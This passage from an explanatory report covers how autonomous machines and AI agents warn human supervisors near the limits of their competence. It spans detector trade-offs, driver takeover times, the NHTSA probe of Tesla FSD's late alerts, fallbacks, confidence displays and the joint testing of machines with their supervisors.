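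If only one situation in 1,000 is beyond the robot's competence, the same detector wastes more time than it saves. Per 10,000 situations, it gives about 9.5 true warnings and 500 false ones, which save 380 minutes but use up 509. Fewer than 2% of its warnings are true, which is below the 2.5% threshold. The makers would need a better detector or a stricter setting.

These calculations assume that the supervisor responds to the five-hundredth warning as promptly as to the first. False warnings change how people behave, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

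A second check can remove many false warnings. If another detector with the same accuracy has to confirm each warning, about 90 true warnings and 25 false ones remain, so 78% of the remaining warnings are true. However, missed failures double from about 5 to 10, and the check takes time. The calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated errors.

### Fitting the warning into the time available

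A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in fog with 100 metres of visibility has 3.3 seconds from the moment a stopped vehicle comes into view until it hits it. Handing the problem to the driver takes much longer. The figures below are illustrative and assume firm braking at 6 metres per second squared:

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the problem | 0.5 s | 15 m |
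| The alert starts and the driver notices it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and takes control | 3 s | 90 m |
| The car brakes to a stop | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 9 s | 195 m |

The driver needs almost twice the available distance to stop. A louder alarm can't solve this, because braking alone takes 75 metres and leaves only 0.8 seconds for everything else. The software has to warn the driver when it detects the fog, instead of when it detects the stopped vehicle. If it detects the fog bank 200 metres ahead, the driver gains 6.7 seconds and can take over and start slowing down in clear air.

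The car can also slow down by itself. With the 4 seconds of delay in the table, a car can stop within 100 metres only if it is travelling at about 18 metres per second (65 km/h) or less. If the driver needs 6 seconds to take control instead of 3, the maximum speed falls to 45 km/h.

Measured takeover times vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found an average of about 3 seconds in earlier research, much of which had put drivers under time pressure. They then let 26 drivers in a simulator take over without time pressure. These drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, typically about 4.5 seconds if they had nothing else to do and 6 seconds if they were reading.

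Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took longer when they:

- held a phone or another device
- were doing something that kept their eyes off the road
- received a visual alert with no sound or vibration
- had not experienced a takeover earlier in the experiment
- faced a less urgent situation

Drivers may not drive well as soon as they take back control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control.

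Simulator drivers know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, so an owner who has gone months without a takeover request may well respond more slowly. A time budget should therefore allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. Even the 10-second minimum in the UN's lane-keeping regulation would have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator.

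### Tesla's late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

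By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect glare and other common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

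Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert might not have prevented the crash.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening document, the agency extended its concern to the updated software and listed six more recent incidents to examine. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

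The nine crashes show that warnings sometimes come late or not at all, but they can't show how often, because there is no crash report when a warning works. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so there may have been more than nine.

Tesla's website says in small print that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous. In April 2025, the company said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the decision to drop radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that ordinary radar adds so much noise that cameras alone are safer. He accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone but said that none existed. Electrek,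 an outlet critical of Tesla, disputes this.

A camera-only car could still warn its driver in time if it recognised a bad image early enough. But a different kind of sensor would let the software check the cameras' images. If radar showed a vehicle ahead and the cameras did not, the disagreement could trigger a warning.

In July, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, and the answers to several would supply the figures for a time budget. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD disengaging. It also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, the counts of true and false detections, and Tesla's data on drivers' reaction times.

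In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. Given the evidence that people respond more slowly to purely visual alerts, removing the chime probably took away time that drivers needed.

The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, he praised a video of a driver who made espresso with the seat pushed too far back to reach the steering wheel. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. A driver who believed Musk's statements would have had little reason to expect an alert.

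Tesla has also faced scrutiny over unnecessary braking. On the day of the July letter, NHTSA closed an evaluation of unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A maker that raises a threshold to prevent false braking will miss more real hazards unless it also improves the detector. NHTSA has asked Tesla what trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

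Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including those on alerts, crash data and false braking. In November, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 and claimed a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gave no baseline for that figure. The figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining interventions followed a timely warning. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

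### Learning when to hand over

A machine can also learn from people's responses when it needs them. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, describe planning software that chooses each action together with a level of autonomy:

| Level | How the machine acts | What the person can signal |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The person does the task | Nothing |
| Verified | The machine asks before it acts | Approval or disapproval |
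| Supervised | The machine acts while a person watches | An override, or nothing |
| Unsupervised | The machine acts without needing supervision | An override if a person is there, or nothing |

In one example, a parked truck blocks a self-driving car's lane. The car can wait, edge into the oncoming lane for a better view, or drive around the truck. At first it may have to ask a person before it edges out. Each response improves the car's estimate of how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override that action in that situation. The software then looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, which combines penalties for the task itself, for operating at each level of autonomy and for the burden on the person. Designers can also set fixed rules, such as no autonomous driving in a school zone.

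Basich and colleagues define competence as the least costly level of autonomy for an action, given perfect knowledge of how the person would respond. This differs from a competence boundary, which depends on measured performance.

The inspection robot could decide the same way whether to ask before opening a door. If asking takes 1 minute and opening a door against the supervisor's wishes is as bad as losing 50 minutes, the robot should stop asking once the chance of refusal falls below 2%. It would need about 150 approvals in a row to be 95% confident of that.

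Sometimes a person's answers look random because the machine lacks a detail that the person is using. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that receives approval for half of its requests to open closed doors. Once it considers the door's size, it finds that the person approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one. Their method searches for such details whenever the feedback seems inconsistent. In simulated package deliveries, a robot using the method was more competent and had lower costs than one that couldn't add details.

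The person may also know about dangers the machine can't sense, such as black ice on a pavement. The machine can learn to ask for help there without understanding why.

But this approach works only if the person already knows what the machine can do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that competence, as they define it, depends partly on how the person perceives the machine's abilities. If the supervisor wrongly believes that the inspection robot can read gauges through glare from a wet floor, they will approve every request to work there. The robot will then learn to work there unsupervised, even though it often misreads gauges in the glare. With an overcautious supervisor, the robot would keep asking about tasks it does well.

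The 2020 method also assumes that a person nearly always responds the same way to the same request. That is doubtful over a long period, because a supervisor who is tired or has come to trust the robot may approve things they would once have refused. Makers should therefore let a robot reduce its supervision only when both the approvals and measured results support the change.

The 2022 model also leaves out the process of transferring control. It can show that a driver's help would be worth having, but not whether the driver could provide it within 3.3 seconds.

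### Choosing a fallback

Basich and colleagues suggest a rule that a car may not hand control to a drowsy driver. The car then needs a fallback, as it also does when a driver doesn't answer an alert. Engineers usually try to preserve some of the machine's usefulness before giving it all up.

The mildest fallback is to reduce speed or scope. A car in fog can slow to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see, although this is risky if the traffic behind doesn't slow down too. The inspection robot could stop reading gauges in smoke but keep reporting temperatures. An agent that is unsure which files the lawyers need could list the duplicates without deleting any.

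Remote help lets one person support many machines, as long as they don't all need it at once. If 1,000 robotaxis each request help once every ten hours and each request takes 3 minutes, five remote workers will be busy on average. A company might employ ten to be safe, but if a citywide problem makes all 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, ten workers will need five hours to answer them. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo said that a spike in requests from cars at dark traffic lights had caused delays and contributed to congestion. A car that loses contact or has to wait too long still needs its own fallback.

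Stopping is the most common last resort, but it can create a new hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. In one, another vehicle hit a stopped Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it isn't known whether the cars had stopped because of a fallback, but a stationary car is in the same danger either way.

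Fog makes that danger worse because the same fog that made the first car stop also hides it from the driver behind. If a driver following at 30 metres per second first sees the stopped car from 100 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to react, they will cover 45 metres before they start to brake. They will brake over the remaining 55 metres and still hit the car at about 56 km/h.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the machine is and what it is doing:

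| Machine | Stopping is usually safe | Stopping is dangerous | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | In a car park | In a motorway lane | Slow down and drive to the hard shoulder |
| Inspection robot | In a wide corridor | In front of a fire exit | Back out along the route it has just driven |
| Drone | On the ground | In the air | Land at a site chosen before take-off |
| File agent | Between tasks | Halfway through moving a folder | Finish the move or restore the original |

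Better fallbacks require the machine to keep some of its abilities for longer. To stop on the hard shoulder, for example, a car has to start pulling over while its cameras can still detect enough of the road to get it there. Designers therefore need to allow separate time for the fallback.

Software agents can often undo their work, which physical machines rarely can. An agent can save a copy of the drive before it starts, use a recycle bin and prepare changes for a person to approve. With the values in the first table, making a mistake easy to undo raises the warning threshold from 2.5% to 62.5%, so the agent can do most of its work without interrupting anyone to ask.

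The agent should leave emails and payments until last because they are difficult or impossible to take back. It should never treat silence as approval. If nobody answers, it can continue with steps it can undo, pause before the first one it can't, and contact a second person. When somebody replies, the agent should check whether the files have changed before continuing.

### Should a person be the fallback?

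Relying on a person is hardest to justify when there is little time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that detects a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead and reacts within half a second can stop in 90 metres. If it handed over to the driver instead, stopping would take 195 metres. An automatic response also doesn't depend on the driver being awake or looking at the road.

The controls that makers use to keep drivers attentive may not be enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the company concluded that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. The person may also take the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, comparing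 the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The best argument for keeping a person is that an automatic fallback works only if it detects the problem in time. In the nine Tesla crashes, the software detected the problem too late or not at all, so an automatic slowdown controlled by the same software would also have come too late. Only an attentive driver or an independent sensor could have helped. Drivers may have prevented many similar crashes, which would not appear in NHTSA's records. A person may also be able to work out a response to a situation the designers never considered.

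The disagreement is therefore largely about which failures the machine can detect, and how early. If it detects a limit with plenty of time left, it should call a person and use its fallback if nobody answers. With only seconds left, it should act first and let the person decide what happens afterwards. The hardest cases are the limits it doesn't detect, because a driver can catch those only by watching constantly, which people do badly. It is better to add a different kind of sensor or keep the system off the road in those conditions than to demand more attention from the driver.

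A machine can use both a person and an automatic fallback. If 1 driver in 20 fails to take over in time and the fallback fails in 1 of 10 attempts, both fail in only 1 case in 200, provided their failures are unrelated. Fog makes them related, because it makes the driver slower to understand the road and hides the hard shoulder from the cameras.

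## What to show people and how they respond

A supervisor will take over from the inspection robot in smoke faster if they already know where the robot is and what it was doing. A warning is too short to include all of that, so the supervisor needs to learn it beforehand from a display that shows the robot's state during normal operation.

### What to show between warnings

The National Academies committee compared several published lists of what a transparent system should show. Most include the system's mode, goals, plans and progress. Some add the data behind its assessments, its confidence, and its ability to cope with what comes next. An item deserves space on the screen if it helps someone make a decision. For the inspection robot, the display might look like this:

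| Item | Example | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | "Driving itself" | Does the supervisor need to steer? |
| View of the situation | A map of the people and obstacles it has detected | Has it missed something that the supervisor should correct? |
| Data quality | "Camera contrast 40% below normal" | Should someone clean the lens or check the gauge in person? |
| Confidence | "About 1 in 50 readings like this is wrong" | Is this reading good enough to act on? |
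| What comes next | "Haze thickening, stairs in 4 minutes" | Should the supervisor put other work aside or change the route? |

People most need to know a machine's mode when it changes, because if a robot stops steering and its supervisor doesn't notice, nobody is steering. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) recommends that displays make modes and boundary conditions stand out, and that they support people through unexpected switches to manual control.

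Showing people the robot's view of the situation can reveal errors that the robot can't detect. If its map shows an empty corridor but the camera picture shows a ladder, the supervisor can see the problem even though the robot's confidence is high. The National Academies committee calls for more research on helping people recognise when a system is near its limits, particularly when the system can't detect this itself.

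A single confidence figure can hide what the robot is unsure about. The committee describes a model by Endsley and Jones that separates four kinds of uncertainty. In the corridor, the smoke meter might be faulty (*data*), or the robot might not know whether it is detecting smoke or steam (*comprehension*), whether the smoke will thicken (*projection*), or whether turning back would work (*decision*). The supervisor would check the meter in the first case and look at the camera picture in the second, but couldn't tell which to do from "60% confident" alone.

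### Live status and later explanations

The committee distinguishes *display transparency*, which helps people understand the system as it acts, from *explainability*, which gives the reasons for something it has already done or recommended. When time is short, people have to decide from the live display, and explanations mostly help them understand the system better next time. During a fire, the supervisor needs to know that the robot can't see the stairs, but they can wait until the next day to read why it mistook steam for smoke on an earlier patrol.

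The distinction matters less when the work can wait. An agent that pauses before deleting a folder can explain its reasons while the user decides.

Researchers disagree about how much to show people while a system is working. The committee cites Miller (2021), who argues that people in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works, so they must learn about it in training, briefings and debriefings. Others reply that a system that learns will change, leaving people with an outdated idea of what it can do. A plant can divide the information by how fast it changes. Training can cover lasting limits, such as the robot's inability to read gauges in smoke, and a short briefing can cover each software update. The display can then focus on the current patrol.

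### What a warning should contain

A warning should tell people what has changed, how sure the system is, how long they have and what they should do. In their 2022 experiment, Conlon and colleagues used one-line reports such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". That was enough for a report before a task, but a live warning in the same style would be weak:

> Robot 3 has bad confidence in reaching its goal.

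A stronger version would be:

> Stop robot 3 or take control within 75 seconds. Smoke is hiding the stairs ahead. In tests with smoke this thick, the robot failed to detect stairs 8 times in 10. If you do nothing, it will stop 2 metres short of the stairs.

The weak version leaves the supervisor to find out what is wrong and whether it is urgent, which could use up much of the lead time. The strong version puts the action and the deadline first, in case the supervisor reads no further.

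An agent's warning can follow the same pattern. For example, the agent can write, "3 of the 214 duplicates mention a lawsuit. Keep or delete them? The agent will delete nothing until you answer." The user can answer that in seconds, which makes it a stronger warning than "Some files may need review."

The strong warning uses a count, "8 times in 10", because people handle counts better than probabilities. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to be ill. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts. They were still wrong in more than half of cases with counts, so the machine should do the arithmetic and show the result.

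Evidence that graded warnings improve performance is mixed. Schuler cites a 1988 experiment with just six people, in which alarms with four levels of likelihood worked better than simple on-off alarms only when the participants' other task was difficult. In a 2017 radar simulation, a likelihood display didn't make people better at telling targets from other objects. In Schuler's own work, people who received likelihood information adjusted to the automation only slightly faster.

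When people have less than a second to act, even a very short message from a machine can make the team perform worse. Lee, Paleja and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication*, paired people with a robot arm to return table-tennis balls. Each person had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to hit a ball or leave it to the robot. In some rounds, the robot called out "Mine" or "Got it" when it was going to try. Teams did worse when the robot spoke (p = 0.037), and people felt less safe (p = 0.009). The robot was announcing what it would do, not warning that it was about to fail, so the result may not carry over to warnings, though a full sentence would hardly have helped in so little time.

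### Reporting confidence before a task

Conlon and colleagues tested whether a robot's self-assessment helps people decide when to rely on it. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could let the robot drive itself, steer it by hand or abort the run. Falling into a crater ended the run in failure, and debris could push the robot off course while it drove itself.

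Before some runs, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". It based the report on 100 simulations of the task for some participants and chose a label at random for others.

Participants failed less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. They also aborted more often, so some of the avoided failures became aborted runs instead of successes. Participants started each run with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure or 3 for aborting. Aborting was therefore a better choice than letting the robot drive only when the chance of failure was above 60%. The published results don't show how many of the aborted runs would have failed.

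Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, reporting a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But calculating it from their test statistic and number of runs gives about 0.15, which researchers would usually call small.

The paper also mentions small increases in two kinds of trust, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for trust in the robot's capability and 0.25 for trust in its reliability). The robot's driving ability had a far larger effect. People who worked with the robot that drove better rated both kinds of trust about one standard deviation higher.

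The most worrying result is that people tended to steer more when the robot reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence, even when its reports were random. A maker who adds a poor self-assessment therefore can't count on people to ignore it when it is wrong.

### Does more information overload people?

A display with five items per robot gives a supervisor of six robots 30 things to watch, which could add to their workload and slow them down.

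Most experiments haven't found that transparency adds to people's workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. When people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it, transparency tended to improve their awareness and performance without adding workload. The review doesn't draw the same conclusion for people who only monitored, and results varied with the task and the design of the display. A good display may keep workload from rising partly by saving people from working out the system's state themselves.

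The kind of information matters too. The National Academies committee reports an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) in which people could accept or reject an AI system's recommendations:

| Information added | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The system's reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Its uncertainty as well | +2% | +14% |

Showing people uncertainty did little to help them accept good advice, but it helped them reject bad advice, which matters more near the limits of the machine's competence.

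Studies have also found drawbacks. The committee cites a 2019 driving study by Kunze and colleagues in which showing the car's uncertainty improved takeovers but increased workload. Other studies found that too much information sometimes made things worse for people with certain personality traits. In a 1990 experiment, people took longer to decide when the system showed high confidence.

These results favour a display that people can read at a glance, with details available on request. A builder should measure workload with as many robots as one supervisor will oversee, because a display that works well for one robot may overload a person supervising six.

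### When stated confidence persuades people

Showing a language model's uncertainty should help people catch its mistakes, but recent experiments often find that it doesn't. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, either about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning or about each word:

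| Uncertainty shown | Participants' accuracy | Agreed with the model | Opened a link to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 67% | 56% |
| For the whole answer | 62% | 66% | No significant change |
| For each step | 65% | 67% | 32% |
| For each word | 65% | 73% | No significant change |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, although half its answers were wrong. Showing uncertainty for each step made them less likely to check a source. The size of that drop is doubtful, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers don't match its overall figure. But people in this group also did fewer web searches. They may have felt that studying a diagram of the model's reasoning was enough of a check.

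Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays didn't improve accuracy because models are often overconfident and the questions were hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that points to another reason. Confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If the supervisor can't read a blurred gauge either, flagging it doesn't help unless they have another source, such as a colleague in the corridor. The same summary reports that hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

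An AI's stated confidence also affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that sureness on a seven-point scale. They averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether its advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 5.8 against 5.7. Both differences were small, and the type of explanation had no effect.

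Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, they relied on it too little and would have done much better by always accepting its answer.

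The best evidence that people can resist misleading confidence comes from Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people an AI's confidence in 50 judgements and asked each time whether the AI was right. Participants had nothing else to go on and learned the correct answer immediately after each judgement. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns:

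| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was always too confident or too cautious. They had much more trouble correcting for one whose confidence was reversed, and 44% of that group never learned to use it well. This is another reason to put discrimination ahead of calibration.

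But the conditions were unusually favourable. A perfect observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell whether an answer was right 97% of the time, far more often than with the language-model agents tested on GAIA. A supervisor also rarely finds out at once whether a gauge reading was right, and may never find out for most readings. The plant can help by showing how often past readings at a given confidence were correct, for example 41 of the last 50 spot-checked readings marked "90% sure".

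### How people treat imperfect warnings

People respond less readily to warnings that are often false. Schuler pooled results from 22 studies in which people did one task themselves and received automated help with another. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the share that people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. The share they checked first fell by about 5 points, though that figure comes from only three of the studies. Checking is often sensible, but it leaves less time to act.

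Some people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Only 16% of the earlier detector's warnings were true. A supervisor who couldn't tell true warnings from false ones, and answered 16% of them, would respond to about 15 of the 95 real problems and miss the other 80. In one of the experiments Schuler reviews, just under 10% of participants instead ignored every alarm when 25% were true and answered every alarm when 75% were true.

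Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant control room. When few alarms were true and participants couldn't check them, they ignored many. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other work became more demanding. A live camera picture beside each warning would make checking easy, so it should help the plant's supervisor, though perhaps least on the busiest nights.

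After missed warnings, people learn that silence doesn't mean safety and start watching the raw data themselves, which takes time from their other work. In a flight simulation that Schuler describes, Dixon and Wickens (2006) gave participants an aid that watched for system failures. Participants did worse at their other tasks when the aid missed failures, and worse at dealing with the failures when it gave false alarms.

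The two effects are not always separate. In a second experiment, in 2007, false alarms made people less willing to trust both the aid's alarms and its silence. Participants with this aid did worse at a tracking task than people with no aid.

People may react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that the share of alarms people acted on without checking fell by about 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. A smaller drop in the share of silences that were correct, from 98% to 93%, had a similar effect on people's willingness to trust silence. Schuler's pooled data show a difference in the same direction, but not a clear one.

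The better balance between false alarms and misses depends on how easily people can check an alarm and on what else they have to do, so makers should not always prefer false alarms. In a study of student pilots watching for air traffic conflicts, an aid with four false alarms for every miss led to better performance than one with equal numbers of each. But in Dixon and Wickens's second experiment, the aid with false alarms did more damage than the one with misses.

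### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. According to Schuler, they collected 35 results from 20 studies and compared people working with an aid to people working without one. Performance fell as the aid became less reliable, and the benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 0.70. Below that, people did worse than they would have done alone.

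The figure is a useful warning but not a design limit. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results, so other differences between the studies mattered at least as much. The break-even point must also depend on how well people do without the aid. A supervisor who reads 99% of gauges correctly gains little accuracy from an aid that is right 90% of the time, but someone who can barely see the dial might gain a lot.

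Overall reliability is a particularly poor guide when trouble is rare. If 1% of situations are beyond the robot's competence, an alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time and would easily pass a 0.70 threshold.

Schuler later found that people switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly acting on them unchecked when about 70% of alarms were true. They made the same switch for silence when it was right about 60% of the time. Schuler takes the similarity between these figures and Wickens and Dixon's figure for overall reliability as a sign that people check when they should. The support is weak because the share of alarms that are true is not the same as overall reliability, and few studies measured checking.

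Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, say that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 0.75, but that people may keep depending on it even if they would do better by ignoring it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that aids gave a clear benefit on difficult tasks. When the experimenters mixed aids of different reliability at random, overall reliability mattered less and whether each piece of advice was right mattered more. The inspection robot's readings are such a mixture, good in clear air and bad in smoke.

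A plant deciding whether to buy a warning system can therefore compare how supervisors perform with and without it in each condition that matters. The plant shouldn't accept or reject the system because it scores 0.72 or 0.68.

### What people do when the alarm is silent

A good alarm may make people less watchful. If the robot has always warned the supervisor in time, the supervisor will reasonably take silence to mean all is well. This is the automation conundrum again, and Lehle and Kaesmayr conclude from it that human oversight can't rely on an operator's vigilance alone.

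Schuler's pooled results fit this. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, the share of silences people accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. The share they checked fell by a similar amount, but only two studies measured that.

Much of this reliance on silence is a benefit. If silence is right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who keeps checking wastes most of that effort. People also change their behaviour when they see that silence is unreliable, as Gérard and Manzey's participants did. But those participants experienced many misses in a short experiment, while a plant supervisor might experience only one, and that miss could result in an accident.

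Transparent displays may reduce the problem. The National Academies committee cites Wickens and colleagues (2022), whose review of 15 studies found significant support for the idea that transparency offsets some of the harm of being out of the loop. A supervisor who sees contrast falling on the display has a reason to look at the camera before the alarm sounds. This helps only if the supervisor glances at the display, which they may do less often as they come to trust the alarm.

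The display should therefore also help the supervisor interpret the absence of an alarm, because when the smoke meter has failed, no alarm will sound and the corridor may not be clear of smoke. The supervisor can learn from "Smoke meter passed its last test at 06:00" that the meter was working then, and from "No monitor for glare from wet floors" that they still have to check for glare themselves. The makers can list only the unmonitored failures they know about, so they should add to the list whenever a test or an accident reveals another.

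## Testing the machine and its human partner together

Makers should use testing to find failures, such as misread gauges in glare, before they cause an accident. Testing the robot alone can show whether it raises an alarm in smoke, but not whether a supervisor who is also watching five other robots will understand the alarm and send a stop command in time. Some tests therefore need to include supervisors.

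### A test sequence with pass marks

The inspection robot could go through the six stages below. The figures are invented but follow the requirement for its stairwell warning.

| Stage | What testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | Run patrols in clear air, in light haze, in glare and with one lamp out | At least 98% of readings correct in each condition, and at most 1 false warning in 500 patrols |
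| Towards the boundary | Thicken the smoke in small steps | The robot flags its readings as unreliable before their accuracy falls below 98% |
| Beyond the boundary | Send the robot towards the stairs with visibility below 5 metres | At most 1 approach in 100 without a warning at least 60 seconds ahead |
| Handover | Stage the same event for supervisors who don't expect it | At least 95% of them send the right command in time |
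| No response | Leave the alarm unanswered, with the camera and rangefinder covered | The robot stops at least 2 metres short of the stairs in at least 99% of trials |
| In service | Log every warning, takeover and stop | Any missed warning, or five false warnings in a month, triggers an investigation |

The second stage uses small steps because a jump from clear air to thick smoke would skip the conditions in which accuracy starts to fall. If accuracy holds at 99% down to 8 metres of visibility and then drops to 60% at 7, the robot has very little time to warn anyone. Testers should also thin the smoke afterward to check that the alarm clears and doesn't flicker on and off near its threshold.

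The last pass mark allows for chance variation. A robot that averages exactly 1 false warning in 500 patrols would produce five or more in a month less than 2% of the time, so a month with five or more would suggest that the robot or the plant has changed.

A repair after one stage can invalidate the results of another. If the robot fails to give warnings in thick smoke, its makers may increase the smoke detector's sensitivity, which will probably cause more false warnings in light haze. Testers would then have to repeat the first stage as well as the third.

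### Scoring the warnings

To score the warnings, testers label each trial by whether the robot could have handled it without help. They then count missed warnings among the trials it couldn't have handled and false warnings among the rest.

A robot that should fail the test can appear to pass if late warnings aren't counted as misses. Suppose the robot makes 400 approaches that it could not have handled, and it warns in time in 391, late in 6 and not at all in 3. If its makers count only the last 3, they can report a miss rate of 0.75%, which is within the limit. The correct count includes the late warnings, giving 9 misses, or 2.25%, more than twice the limit.

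Testers should report the whole spread of lead times, because an average can hide late warnings. If half the warnings came 130 seconds ahead and half came 20 seconds ahead, the average would be 75 seconds, but the supervisor would still respond too late half the time.

For the stairwell requirement, testers can use the fixed smoke meter to label when a warning is needed, since the two sides have agreed that visibility below 5 metres calls for one. No such meter exists for glare from a wet floor, so testers have to find out what the robot would have done. One run could succeed by luck, so they should repeat the run under the same conditions and label those conditions beyond the robot's competence if its success rate falls below the required level.

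### When a person has taken over

Once a safety operator takes control, nobody sees how the trial would have ended. Say the robot makes 200 approaches in glare. In 150 of them nobody intervenes, and it fails 3 times. In the other 50, the operator stops it. The failure rate without intervention could be anywhere from 1.5%, if all 50 would have gone well, to 26.5%, if all 50 would have failed. Leaving those 50 out gives 2%, which is probably far too low, because the operator stepped in when things looked bad.

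The same gap affects the warnings. If the supervisor stops the robot as soon as it sounds an alarm, the record doesn't show whether the warning was true or false, so prompt responses make the warning function harder to score.

Testers can recover some of the labels by replaying the recorded camera images through the robot's software and checking its output against the truth. This works well for gauge readings, because the software's answer doesn't change what the camera saw, but it works badly for driving. If the supervisor turned the robot left where the software would have gone straight on, the recording doesn't contain the images the camera would have captured on the straight path.

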